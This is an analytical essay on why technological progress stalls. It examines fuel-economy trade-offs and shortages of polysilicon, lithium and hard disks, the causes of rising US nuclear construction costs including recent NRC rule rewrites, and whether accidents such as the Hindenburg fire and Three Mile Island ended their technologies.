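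The test works only if models differ from one another. Cars with 100 and 300 horsepower were on sale in the same year, so an analyst can compare their fuel economy to estimate how much extra fuel more power requires. Nearly all jets cruise at similar speeds, so sales data are little help in estimating how much extra fuel more speed requires, and an analyst has to calculate it from aerodynamics. The test also misses improvements in any metric that the analyst leaves out. If safety equipment made cars heavier, for example, the equation would include the added weight but not the lives saved.

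The claim that engineering effort moved to another measure is testable if two conditions hold. Buyers must value the other measure, preferably as shown by what they pay for it, and engineers must be able to trade it for the stalled one at a rate that someone can estimate. Without these conditions, the claim would be impossible to disprove, because almost every product gets better in some respect each year. Horsepower meets both conditions. A new car's larger touchscreen fails the second, so it isn't evidence of whether engines have stopped improving. Processor designers' switch from higher clock speeds to more cores needs the same check, as does AI developers' shift of computing from training models to running them.

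A technology has truly stalled only if its best available versions show no improvement on any measure that buyers value, including cost, while research spending holds steady. The pause must also last longer than the usual gap between the technology's advances.

New jets since 2020 are a candidate for a true stall, because both their speed and their fuel use are flat. But fuel use was also flat from 1995 to 2004 and then fell by almost a quarter in 15 years. The pandemic also disrupted deliveries, and some engineering effort went into range. The Airbus A321XLR, for example, carries extra fuel and a stronger structure to fly farther, which makes it less efficient than other recent models. Hameed and Rutherford mainly blame the lack of new designs. Each new generation has typically burned about 15 percent less fuel than the one it replaced, but 99 percent of the jets delivered since 2020 belong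 to types that regulators had certified before then. Hameed and Rutherford also cite an estimate that cost-effective technology could cut the fuel use of new aircraft by up to 2.2 percent a year until 2034. If that is right, this is not yet a true stall, because engineers know how to make more efficient aircraft and manufacturers have chosen not to launch them.

### How quickly these plateaus can end

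When engineers have used technical gains to improve one measure, they can later shift some of those gains to another without inventing anything. Knittel calculated that if the new vehicles of 2006 had kept their technology but returned to the weight and power of 1980, their average fuel economy would have risen by 28 percent, from 25.8 to 33.1 mpg. If cars had also regained their 1980 share of sales, it would have reached 36.6 mpg. Drivers would have had to accept slower and lighter vehicles, and any further gain would have required better technology.

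Between 2004 and 2008, buyers took part of that gain as better fuel economy, which rose by roughly 10 percent in new cars after two decades of stagnation. Petrol prices rose by more than 70 percent in those years while the fuel economy standard for cars did not change, so prices are the most likely cause. In February 2026 the EPA abolished its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which had pushed carmakers towards higher fuel economy. Cheap petrol could now lead them to put more of their progress into power and size again.

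Demand that has been satisfied can grow again if tastes or uses change. TechRadar's *LG reportedly stops making 8K OLED panels* describes production as on hold, and LG could restart it if people began to buy much larger screens.

An earlier ICCT analysis found that fuel prices alone had not consistently made new jets more efficient, and that efficiency improved substantially in only two of the five decades from 1960 to 2010. Carmakers redesign a model about every five years, so they can respond to expensive petrol fairly quickly. Boeing and Airbus, however, do not plan to replace their best-selling single-aisle jets until the mid-2030s, so airlines that want a more efficient design before then have few options.

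## Input shortages that interrupt falling costs

When a raw material becomes scarce, the manufacturers that use it often have to wait for another company to build a factory or open a mine. Until then, their costs may stop falling, even if their engineers are making as much progress as before. Carmakers, by contrast, can respond to expensive petrol by redesigning their own models.

An input shortage usually starts when demand for a product grows faster than suppliers of the input can expand. While suppliers have spare capacity, competition keeps the input's price near the highest running cost among the plants needed to meet demand. Once every plant is at full capacity, buyers bid against one another and the price can rise to many times that cost. High prices attract investment, but new plants take years to build and often open at about the same time. The price can then fall below what owners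 need to recover their construction costs, because they will keep running a finished plant as long as sales cover wages, electricity and other running costs.

The cost of one unit of the product is

cost = p × q + r

where p is the price of the input, q is the quantity each unit needs, and r is everything else. When applied to a selling price, r also includes the manufacturer's profit. A shortage raises p, which can hide continuing falls in q and r.

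### Polysilicon, 2004 to 2008

Polysilicon is the very pure silicon in computer chips and most solar cells. In January 2004 Germany raised the price it guaranteed for solar electricity, and solar installations worldwide grew by 90 percent that year, according to Bernreuter Research's *What is driving the roller-coaster ride of the polysilicon price?* (2025). Chipmakers were buying more silicon too. Polysilicon producers had overbuilt before a 1998 downturn in the chip industry, so they wanted prepaid long-term contracts before expanding again. Solar companies were used to cheap silicon and mostly refused such contracts until 2005.

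Bernreuter Research's *Why China dominates the global polysilicon market* says that a new plant can easily take three years to build and bring into full production. It also mentions a 1999 study for the European Commission that predicted a shortage towards 2005.

The table combines silicon prices from Bernreuter Research with US module prices from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The module prices come from *Photovoltaic Cell and Module Shipments by Type, Trade, and Prices, 1982-2009* and, for later years, *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2006–22*. They are not adjusted for inflation. The spot price is the price for immediate delivery.

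| Year | Polysilicon, average spot price ($/kg) | Solar modules ($/watt) |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 28 | 3.17 |
| 2004 | 45 | 2.99 |
| 2005 | 115 | 3.19 |
| 2006 | 250 | 3.50 |
| 2007 | 330 | 3.37 |
| 2008 | 360 | 3.49 |
| 2009 | 80 | 2.79 |
| 2010 | 60 | 1.96 |
| 2011 | 56 | 1.59 |
| 2012 | 22 | 1.15 |
| 2013 | 17 | 0.75 |

Module prices fell by about 5 percent a year in the decade to 2003, then rose by 10 percent over the next five years.

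In 2003 a module needed about 14 grams of silicon per watt, and by 2005 about 10. At the 2008 spot price, 10 grams would have cost $3.60, more than the whole module sold for, so most manufacturers must have paid much less. de la Tour and Glachant (2013), in *How do solar photovoltaic feed-in tariffs interact*, explain that suppliers sold about 80 percent of silicon under long-term contracts, and that the average price buyers paid rose only to $124 per kilogram. With that price, the formula gives

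2003: 28 × 0.014 + 2.78 = $3.17

2008: 124 × 0.010 + 2.25 = $3.49

All other costs therefore fell by 19 percent while the module's price rose. Adjusted for US inflation of about 17 percent, they fell by 31 percent. If silicon had still cost $28, the 2008 module would have cost about $2.53. Silicon makes up 36 percent of the 2008 price in this calculation. *Solar Costs Heading Down* (MIT Technology Review, 2008) gives a similar share, up to a third of a panel's cost.

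The result is approximate. Silicon use probably fell a little further by 2008, and at 9 grams per watt the other costs would have fallen by 15 percent instead of 19. But subsidised demand may have let module makers take larger profits, in which case their costs fell by more than the formula gives. De la Tour and Glachant found a correlation of 0.91 between silicon and module prices, but caution that this does not show which price drove the other.

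Manufacturers responded to the silicon shortage mainly by cutting thinner wafers. If they had still needed 14 grams of silicon per watt in 2008, they would have paid another 50 cents per watt for it. The American company SunPower already needed less than 8 grams in 2006, and its chief executive told Sun & Wind Energy (2006) that the shortage did not particularly worry him. Solar companies also bought more scrap from chipmakers, and production of thin-film modules, which need no crystalline silicon, more than doubled in 2007. Installations grew by 62 percent that year despite the shortage.

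The spot price of polysilicon peaked at $475 in March 2008. New plants, the financial crisis and a Spanish cap on subsidies brought it down to between $55 and $60 by the second half of 2009. The world had 11 polysilicon plants in 2004 and 61 in 2010, and more than 40 closed between late 2010 and early 2013.

Module prices had been declining by 5 percent a year before the shortage, and they fell below that trend in 2010, about six years after the shortage began. They took longer to return to their trend against cumulative production. Cumulative installations grew roughly 40-fold between 2003 and 2012, so a learning rate of 20 percent, meaning that prices fall 20 percent with each doubling, implies a total fall of 69 percent. Prices fell by 71 percent after inflation.

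A learning curve fitted only to the years after 2008 would make the end of the silicon shortage look like unusually fast learning. Reichelstein and Sahoo (2015), in *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules*, note that analysts questioned whether the steep fall in module prices came from lower costs or from too many factories. *Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics*, which uses company data from 2005 to 2012, found no significant effect of learning or scale after accounting for cheaper raw material and three other factors. De La Tour, Glachant and Ménière (2013), in *Predicting the costs of photovoltaic solar modules in 2020*, included silicon and silver prices in their experience curves.

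A second shortage raised the price of polysilicon from $6.75 per kilogram in June 2020 to $39 in August 2022. By then, modules needed only about a quarter as much silicon per watt as in 2006, so even at the peak the polysilicon cost roughly 10 cents per watt. The average US module price rose from 34 cents per watt in 2021 to 39 cents in 2022. The glut that followed may lead to another shortage. According to PV Tech's *Polysilicon sector could see shortage by 2028 if leaders cut production*, the analyst Johannes Bernreuter thinks widespread plant closures would create the conditions for one by 2028.

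### Lithium and battery packs

Battery packs became more expensive in 2022 for the first time since the research firm BloombergNEF began its yearly survey in 2010. In *Battery prices climb for first time just as more EVs hit market*, Baker (2022) attributes the rise to the cost of lithium, nickel and other metals. The table gives prices in each year's dollars, but the changes exclude inflation.

| Year | Average pack price ($/kWh) | Change |
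|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 151 | +7% |
| 2023 | 139 | −14% |
| 2024 | 115 | −20% |
| 2025 | 108 | −8% |
| 2026 | 117 | +5% |

Lithium prices peaked at the end of 2022. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Hit Record Low of $139/kWh* (2023) explains that production capacity then grew at every stage of the supply chain, while demand grew more slowly than some companies had expected.

Buyers had also switched to lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, which contain no nickel or cobalt. These were 20 percent cheaper than the main alternative in 2022, and Green Car Reports (2022) notes that average prices could have risen further without them. LFP cells still need lithium, so buyers were still exposed to its price. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reports that when metal prices rose again in 2025, manufacturers kept pack prices falling by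 using more LFP cells, signing long-term contracts and hedging, which fixes a price in advance.

Battery pack prices set a new record low within a year of the 2022 rise. Before the shortage, BloombergNEF had forecast an average below $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2024. The actual average was $115, or about $99 in 2021 dollars. If the forecast excluded inflation, as the firm's 2023 forecast did, prices had returned to the forecast level about two years after lithium prices peaked.

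The 2026 increase has several causes. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports that Chinese demand for grid storage exceeded expectations and made LFP cells scarce. Prices of stationary storage racks rose by 23 percent, to $89 per kilowatt-hour, while prices of electric-car packs rose by only 2 percent. Average prices rose by 16 percent in North America, largely because of tariffs and the cost of local production, but fell by 4 percent in Europe. Since policy caused most of the North American increase, more lithium would not reverse it.

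BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. Its one-year forecasts deserve some caution, because it expected no fall in 2023 and a fall in 2026, and was wrong both times. But lithium prices support the new forecast. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, cites Tian Qingjun of the equipment maker Envision, who says that lithium carbonate has fallen from about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000, enough to cut the cost of storage systems by more than 15 percent. A kilowatt-hour of battery needs roughly 0.6 kilograms, so the fall in price saves about 78 yuan, or $12, per kilowatt-hour. That is 13 percent of the average rack price, close to Tian's estimate.

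### Hard disks after the Thai floods

By mid-October 2011, floods in Thailand had damaged factories that helped produce nearly half of the world's hard drives, causing a shortage. The online backup company Backblaze reported in *Farming Hard Drives* that the price of a 3-terabyte drive rose from $129 to $349 in two weeks. Its employees and their friends and families looked for drives wherever they could buy them.

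Backblaze paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte for a hard drive model in September 2011. StorageNewsletter reports that the same model cost 8.3 cents per gigabyte in November, and that Backblaze did not pay 4.4 cents again until September 2013.

The price returned to its old level after two years but did not return to its old trend. Between 2009 and September 2011, Backblaze's cost had fallen from 11.4 cents to 4.4, or by roughly a third each year. At that rate it would have been about 2 cents by September 2013. StorageNewsletter (2022) gives an average of 3.3 cents for 2017 and 1.44 cents for November 2022, a level the old trend would have reached in mid-2014. From 2017 to 2022, the average fell by about 14 percent a year.

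The slowdown continued long after the shortage ended, mainly because perpendicular recording was approaching its density limit. Mergers had also left just three large manufacturers, which may have weakened price competition but doesn't explain why density stopped growing.

### Shortages that may not end

Higher prices do little to increase the supply of some inputs. Iridium, for example, is a metal in one common type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen. Miners produce only 7 or 8 tonnes a year, almost all as a by-product of platinum, and few would expand a platinum mine for the sake of the iridium. If a megawatt of electrolysers needs 0.4 kilograms, the entire supply is enough for

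7,500 / 0.4 ≈ 19,000 megawatts a year

If the supply of an input is fixed, production can grow only if engineers reduce the amount each unit needs. Cutting that amount by 10 percent a year allows production to grow by about 11 percent a year. Manufacturers can also switch to a product that doesn't need the input, such as a type of electrolyser that uses no iridium. If nobody could increase the supply of an input, replace it or use less of it per unit, it would limit production permanently.

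An input whose supply takes a decade to expand is a problem mainly for fast-growing products. If demand grows by 40 percent a year, it is 2.7 times as large after three years and 29 times as large after ten. The owners of a polysilicon plant that takes three years to build can respond mostly to orders they can already see, while the owners of a mine that takes ten years have to rely on a forecast, which can be badly wrong. In 2002, two industry veterans projected the solar industry's silicon needs, and demand through 2010 grew far faster than they projected. If investors build too little each time, shortages can recur for as long as demand keeps growing quickly.

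### Telling a shortage from a material floor

Material costs can also set a permanent floor under a product's price. The floor is the lowest material price at which suppliers can stay in business, multiplied by the smallest quantity of material the product needs to work.

A shortage interrupts falling costs suddenly, as in 2004 and 2011, while a cost floor usually flattens the trend gradually. If a product costs $100, including $20 of material that cannot get cheaper, and all other costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, the first doubling cuts the total cost by 16 percent, the second by 15 percent and the eleventh by only 6 percent.

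The input's price also helps to distinguish a shortage from a cost floor. Producers sold polysilicon for $28 in 2003, so a price of $360 five years later could not reflect what it cost to make. If an input sells for little more than its production cost and the product's price is still flat, a floor is more likely. Spot prices far above contract prices also suggest a shortage, although they can exaggerate it. *Why the spot price for polysilicon is going through the roof* (Bernreuter, 2021) describes how fear of a shortage leads to panic buying, which raises the price further.

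New construction indicates how long a shortage will last. In April 2008, with the spot price of silicon still above $450, the Chinese module maker Trina Solar cancelled its planned polysilicon plant because suppliers were offering better contracts. The spot price began to fall the following month.

One can roughly test a suspected floor by putting the input's normal price into the formula. The average LFP cell cost $58 per kilowatt-hour in 2026. At a normal price of 80,000 yuan a tonne, its lithium costs about $7 per kilowatt-hour, so the cell's price could fall much further before the cost of lithium alone stopped it. A full estimate would add the cell's other materials, including graphite, copper and aluminium.

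## Nuclear power: why construction costs rose

Solar modules and batteries became cheaper again once their shortages ended, but nuclear plants in the United States became more expensive for decades. The work of designing, supervising and building the plants contributed more to the increase than the price of any material.

The usual metric is overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost per kilowatt of capacity if its builders finished it overnight and so paid no interest. It lets analysts compare plants built at different speeds, but it leaves out a large expense. If a builder spends money evenly over T years and pays interest at a yearly rate r, the interest adds this share to the overnight cost:

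(e^(rT) − 1)/(rT) − 1

Interest during construction adds 11 percent to a plant's overnight cost at a rate of 3.5 percent over six years, and 60 percent at a rate of 8 percent over eleven years. Overnight cost excludes this interest, so it understates how much delays add to the total cost.

### Costs that rose with experience

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) collected the overnight costs of 107 American plants and estimated a learning rate of −115 percent. This means the cost per kilowatt rose by 115 percent with each doubling of the country's cumulative nuclear capacity, making it about ten times as high after three doublings. An international guideline for estimating the cost of new reactors assumes that the cost falls by 6 percent per doubling once builders have installed 8 gigawatts of a design, or by 17 percent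 over three doublings.

Because the average for all plants could have hidden savings within particular designs, Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard reactor designs that had each passed 8 gigawatts of total capacity in the United States. Costs rose in all four. The first plant built was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth.

Cumulative capacity grew in the same years as safety rules multiplied and productivity on building sites fell. The learning rate cannot separate these effects, so a negative rate doesn't show that experience made builders worse. Plants with the same reactor design also differed in their other buildings and in how contractors organised the work.

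### Splitting the bill into 61 accounts

To find out what had become more expensive, Eash-Gates and colleagues used a US Department of Energy database that priced one type of plant, with a Westinghouse reactor, in both 1976 and 1987. The database divides the cost into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or site supervision. Each account's share of the increase is

(account's cost in 1987 − its cost in 1976) / (total cost in 1987 − total cost in 1976)

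If the cost of building a plant rose from $1,000 to $2,000 per kilowatt, and the supervision part of that cost rose from $100 to $300, supervision would account for 20 percent of the increase.

Direct costs cover the plant's physical parts and the labour that installs them. Indirect costs, which cover supporting work, caused 72 percent of the increase, even though the reactor model had not changed. The main items were engineering in the contractors' offices, supervision on site, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

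In 1988 the database's compilers attributed the rising costs to many causes, including new safety rules, repeated design changes to meet them, finished work that had to be redone, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. They did not quantify any of these, so Eash-Gates and colleagues studied one part of the plant in more detail.

### The containment building

A containment building is the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor. Its dimensions appear in public drawings, which made it possible to model its direct cost:

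cost per watt = Σ (V/Q) × (f p + w/v)

The sum runs over the building's foundation, shell and dome. V is the volume of the structure, Q the plant's electrical output, f the fraction of the volume that a material fills, p the material's price, w the hourly wage and v the volume of material that one worker installs in an hour. If v halves, the labour cost of the same building doubles.

Between 1976 and 1987, the design of the containment building stayed the same. Its cost rose mainly because workers installed less material per hour, about 40 percent less for steel and 50 percent less for concrete. About 80 percent of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 came after 1987, during the period in which Westinghouse introduced the AP1000 design. The AP1000 has a steel vessel inside a separate concrete building, and in an emergency, air flowing between them helps cool the reactor without an operator.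 Because the two layers no longer support each other, both have to be thicker. The steel became five times as thick, which added more to the cost than any other change in this period.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then attributed the cost changes between 1976 and 2017 to broader causes. Redesign and other research and development accounted for about 30 percent of the increase. This is a net figure, because the AP1000 also allowed cheaper steel and faster installation. Interruptions to on-site work by safety inspectors and quality checks accounted for about another 30 percent. Most of the remaining 40 percent came from declining performance, such as crews waiting for materials, which no rule directly required.

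The 30 percent attributed to safety is probably too low for regulation's full effect, because safety also influenced the redesign and constant inspection may have hurt morale. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgement about how to divide a fall in productivity among several causes. The containment accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of the whole plant's direct cost in 1976 and 1987, so the result may not apply to the rest of the plant.

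The containment building's cost roughly doubled from 1976 to 2017, so eliminating 30 percent of the increase would save about 15 percent of the 2017 cost. In the same model, automating the concrete and steel work could save 34 percent, but the building would still cost 30 percent more than in 1976.

### France, South Korea and China

In France, one state-owned utility ordered dozens of reactors in a few standard series. Arnulf Grubler nevertheless described the French programme in 2010 as a case of negative learning by doing, in which costs rise with experience. France's national audit office published actual construction costs two years later, and Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used them to show that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. The two researchers found that later and larger reactors cost more, but they also found signs of learning among reactors of the same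 size and type. In *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu describes the same pattern, with costs that were stable within each series and jumped when France switched to a new one.

In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus reported that costs had fallen in South Korea, which had imported its first reactors and then standardised its own. Critics objected that no independent body had audited the Korean figures. Eash-Gates and colleagues make the same point about China and Japan. Liu thinks the Korean experience probably resembled China's but could not check the data, which are in Korean. In 2012 and 2013 Korean investigators also found forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some plants may have been cheaper partly because suppliers skipped tests.

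*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that overnight construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. In China, they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since.

| Country | Change in overnight cost | Within a single design |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about tenfold rise | rose in all four standard designs |
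| France | at least twofold rise | roughly stable |
| South Korea | fall, on unaudited figures | – |
| China | halved, then stable | no clear learning in one domestic model, some in another |

Liu gathered the Chinese figures from news reports, yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments that companies file before they build. Most sources give total investment including interest, so Liu subtracted interest at an assumed rate of 3.5 percent. Liu also looked for final costs wherever possible, because they can differ greatly from estimates made before construction. At Taishan, where China built a French design, the cost rose from about 50 billion yuan to 85 billion.

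Liu and colleagues mainly credit domestic supply chains. China first imported whole reactors, then began making the simpler parts itself and, from 2005, safety-critical parts. Some Chinese components, including tubes and cranes, cost half as much as imported ones. Chinese plants with a higher share of domestic content tend to cost less. Liu and colleagues also point to stable rules, cheap loans to state-owned companies, guaranteed electricity prices and a long queue of orders. Chinese builders typically finish a reactor in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States.

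The supply-chain explanation is plausible, but much else changed while domestic content rose. Costs had already halved before China began making the most complex parts, so cheaper civil engineering and simpler components must explain much of the fall. A country with American wages could copy only some of those savings. When Chinese companies built one of their own designs in Pakistan, the plant cost about twice as much as at home.

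Liu found little evidence that practice itself made reactors cheaper. Construction firms put up the buildings faster as they gained experience, but equipment installers became slower, probably because the equipment grew more complicated. The second reactor of a pair took about as long to build as the first.

Liu and colleagues warn that cost levels are harder to compare between countries than cost trends, because the result depends on exchange rates and inflation. A plant that costs 14,000 yuan per kilowatt costs $2,000 per kilowatt at 7 yuan to the dollar. But if 4 yuan buy as much in China as a dollar buys in the United States, $3,500 is the fairer figure. Costs in China halved at either rate, as long as the same rate is used for every year.

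### Vogtle

The cost gap between Chinese reactors and the newest American plant is too large for exchange rates to explain. Two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024, after about ten years of construction each. The project was first estimated to cost $14 billion. Liu puts the final cost at about $15,000 per kilowatt, compared with $1,800 to $2,500 for Chinese reactors. For Vogtle's 2.2 gigawatts, that is about $33 billion. News reports give a total of about $35 billion including financing, so Liu's figure probably includes some interest. The overnight cost, which excludes interest, would still be several times the Chinese one.

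A sister project in South Carolina, VC Summer, used the same design. Its owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

### How much did regulation add?

People who blame regulation for these costs often combine two complaints: that the rules were too strict and that they kept changing. Strict rules add to the cost of every plant, but engineers can design for them if they stay the same. Changes during construction can force builders to tear out finished work.

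The contrast between France and the United States suggests that changing rules did more to raise costs. Safety requirements tightened in both countries, but costs stayed level within each French series and rose within every standard American design. American quality standards became steadily more detailed during the 1970s, and the rate at which workers installed steel and concrete dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident brought many new requirements. France also had a single customer and a central regulator, while many American utilities each ordered their own version of a plant, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules. American costs were also rising before the accident, so the rules that followed it cannot fully explain the increase.

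The best evidence that strict rules raise costs is the containment study's 30 percent figure, but China provides some evidence that they need not raise costs much. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, China moved to reactors with more safety features. The first ones were slow to build and expensive, but Liu finds that the later ones cost about as much as the older models. Many of the later reactors are still under construction, so their final costs could be higher, and Chinese and American inspectors may enforce similar rules differently.

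The evidence for poor project management is unusually direct. In a survey at six American plants built in this era, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing materials and tools, overcrowded work areas and clashes between crews. Missing materials and tools alone accounted for 27 percent of the lost time, or about a fifth of all scheduled hours. Some of these delays began with an inspection or a changed drawing, but missing tools are usually the fault of management.

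Lost skills matter most for the recent projects. Only two American projects have started since the 1990s, VC Summer and Vogtle. Their workers installed steel three to four times more slowly, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly, than the rates in the industry's cost guidelines. Eash-Gates and colleagues list gaps in training and extra quality checks on factory-made modules among the likely causes. A shortage of experienced workers is a weaker explanation for the rising costs of the 1970s, when American companies were building dozens of reactors.

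The AP1000 shows how a new design can delay construction. China had an experienced workforce and a different regulator from the United States, but its first four AP1000s took about nine years each, compared with its usual five or six. At Vogtle, which used the same design, suppliers were inexperienced and construction began before the detailed design was complete. Regulation also slowed the project, even though the main rules were fairly stable, because the builders needed approval for many small departures from the licensed plans.

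Regulation, especially changes to the rules, was therefore probably the largest single cause of rising costs in the 1970s and 1980s, though its share of the increase for a whole plant can't be calculated from the available data. The new design, lost skills and weak management probably mattered more at Vogtle. If so, relaxing the rules now would remove a constraint, but no longer the main one.

### Rewriting the American rules

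The United States is now testing this. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses reactors, to rewrite its regulations. The order required proposals within 9 months and final rules within 18, by 23 November 2026, according to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In March 2026 the agency said it was on target, Nuclear News reported in *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September it had moved the planned dates for several of the most important rules to early 2027, as Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows.

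| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| New licensing framework for all reactor types (Part 53, begun before the order) | final, March 2026 |
| More flexible mandatory hearings | in effect since May 2026 |
| Use of test data from government reactor programmes | final, October 2026 |
| Faster contested hearings | final, October 2026 |
| Licensing of microreactors | proposed; final rule planned for January 2027 |
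| Environmental reviews | proposed; planned for February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | proposed; planned for February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | proposed; planned for February 2027 |

The final rules mostly speed up paperwork. One October rule lets a company support its application with results from reactors that the Departments of Energy or War have tested, though the company must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how its plant differs from the tested one. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The other October rule covers hearings in which opponents contest a licence. These often took years, and the NRC now aims to finish most in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing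 Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will run alongside the technical review instead of after it.

The licensing overhaul that NRC (2026) proposed in July would affect construction more directly. Builders could start some site work earlier, inspectors would concentrate on the systems that matter most for safety, and companies could choose a quality-assurance framework closer to international practice. The containment study found that the direct cost of regulation came from inspections and quality checks, so this rule is more likely than faster hearings to lower overnight costs.

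The most disputed proposal would drop the principle that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Plants currently must stay below fixed dose limits and reduce exposure further where practical. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the NRC would replace ALARA with a graded approach, in which precautions become stricter as workers' doses approach the limit. The limits would stay at 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 for workers. A separate standard for radioactive emissions would rise from 10 millirem a year to 25.

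Supporters of the proposal say ALARA gives designers a standard that keeps changing. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists answers that ALARA already allows trade-offs against cost and that the NRC should improve it. Kathryn Higley, president of a national radiation council, likes parts of the proposal but notes that workers' average doses stayed well below the limit while ALARA applied. She adds that an international commission recommends an average of only 2,000 millirem a year. The proposal would probably have little effect on the cost of building large plants. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, doesn't expect much change at existing large reactors and thinks companies designing new, smaller ones would benefit most.

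### What would settle the question

If regulation is the binding constraint, the next large American reactors should cost much less than Vogtle, and the savings should appear in engineering, supervision and hours of site labour. A lower cost alone would not show that regulation was the constraint, because the next AP1000 will also benefit from a finished design and from people who worked on the last one.

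Comparing American AP1000s with those built in countries that have not changed their rules could help separate the effect of the reform from that of experience. Suppose the next American one costs 40 percent less than Vogtle, and a foreign builder's second project costs 30 percent less than its first. Experience would then explain most of the American saving, and the reform could account for a further cut of about 14 percent (0.60/0.70 ≈ 0.86). If American costs fell by 40 percent while foreign costs stayed level, there would be a strong case that regulation had kept American costs high. If the rules changed and American costs stayed near Vogtle's, something else would be the main obstacle to lower costs. Several projects would be better evidence than one, since a single badly run site could hide the effect of the reform.

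Complete results are about a decade away. If the main rules become final in early 2027, licensing takes 18 months and construction takes six to eight years, the first large plant built entirely under them would open between about 2034 and 2037. The NRC could be issuing licences faster by 2028, but that would reveal little about building costs. Labour hours per cubic metre of concrete would be more informative, and the builders of a project that breaks ground in 2028 could report them by about 2030.

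Smaller reactors may provide evidence sooner. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* reports that four advanced reactors achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. They were part of the department's own testing programme, outside the NRC's commercial licensing, and a test reactor's cost is a poor guide to a power station's cost per kilowatt. Supporters expect advanced reactors to be cheaper to build than today's plants, but sceptics doubt it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The first commercial ones will also be new designs, which have been expensive in every country with good records. Their costs will therefore be a fair test of the new rules only after builders have repeated the same design several times.

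## Accidents and public backlash

American reactors were already becoming more expensive before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the end of new orders. Disasters are easy to blame for a plateau because people remember their dates. Testing whether a disaster caused a plateau requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Useful evidence includes whether the technology was still advancing just before the disaster and whether it kept advancing afterwards in comparable places that had no backlash.

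A backlash probably caused the plateau if the technology was still improving before the accident and kept improving afterwards in places without a backlash. If the trend had already flattened, the accident can only have made a recovery harder. If the technology also stalled in places without a backlash, a shared cause such as cost or a better rival is more likely. This comparison is often imperfect, because a famous accident makes the news everywhere.

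### The Hindenburg and the aeroplane

On 6 May 1937 the German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey. Of the 97 people on board, 35 died, and so did a worker on the ground. Regular airship service across the Atlantic ended that month.

German airships had still been improving. The Graf Zeppelin, which entered service in 1928, had room for 24 passengers and had flown almost 1.7 million kilometres. The Hindenburg had room for 72, and its builders were working on a sister ship. Other countries had already given up. Britain ended its programme after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people. The US Navy lost the Akron in 1933, with 73 deaths, and the Macon in 1935, and built no more large rigid airships. Bad weather destroyed both American ships, which used helium rather than flammable hydrogen, so hydrogen was not the only danger. Britain and the United States are not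 clean comparisons with Germany, since they were reacting to accidents of their own.

Aeroplanes were also about to take the Atlantic route. In June 1939 Pan Am began carrying passengers across the ocean in Boeing 314 flying boats, which cruised at about 300 kilometres per hour, compared with about 125 for the Hindenburg. With 36 passengers in sleeping berths, a flying boat delivered

36 × 300 = 10,800 passenger-kilometres per hour

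with a crew of about 11. A full Hindenburg delivered 72 × 125 = 9,000 with a crew of about 50.

The Hindenburg's sister ship never carried paying passengers because the United States refused to sell Germany helium. Germany scrapped the ship in 1940. Without the Hindenburg fire, airships would probably have kept flying passengers for about two more years, until the war began.

### Reactor orders before and after Three Mile Island

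On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but frightened the public. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who opposed having a nuclear plant within five miles of their home rose from 45 percent in 1976 to 60 percent in April 1979.

The table uses yearly counts from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Unfinished reactors are those that utilities had ordered but neither completed nor cancelled.

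| Period | Orders per year | Cancellations per year | Share of unfinished reactors cancelled per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–74 | 36 | 5 | 4% |
| 1975–78 | 3 | 9 | 6% |
| 1979–84 | 0 | 10 | 11% |

About 91 percent of the fall in orders came before the accident. In the second half of 1974, utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects because their finances had worsened and forecasts of demand had fallen, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The number of cancellations per year hardly changed after the accident, but fewer unfinished reactors remained, so the risk of cancellation for each one nearly doubled. The accident may explain part of that increase, and high interest rates and a recession in the early 1980s probably explain some of it too.

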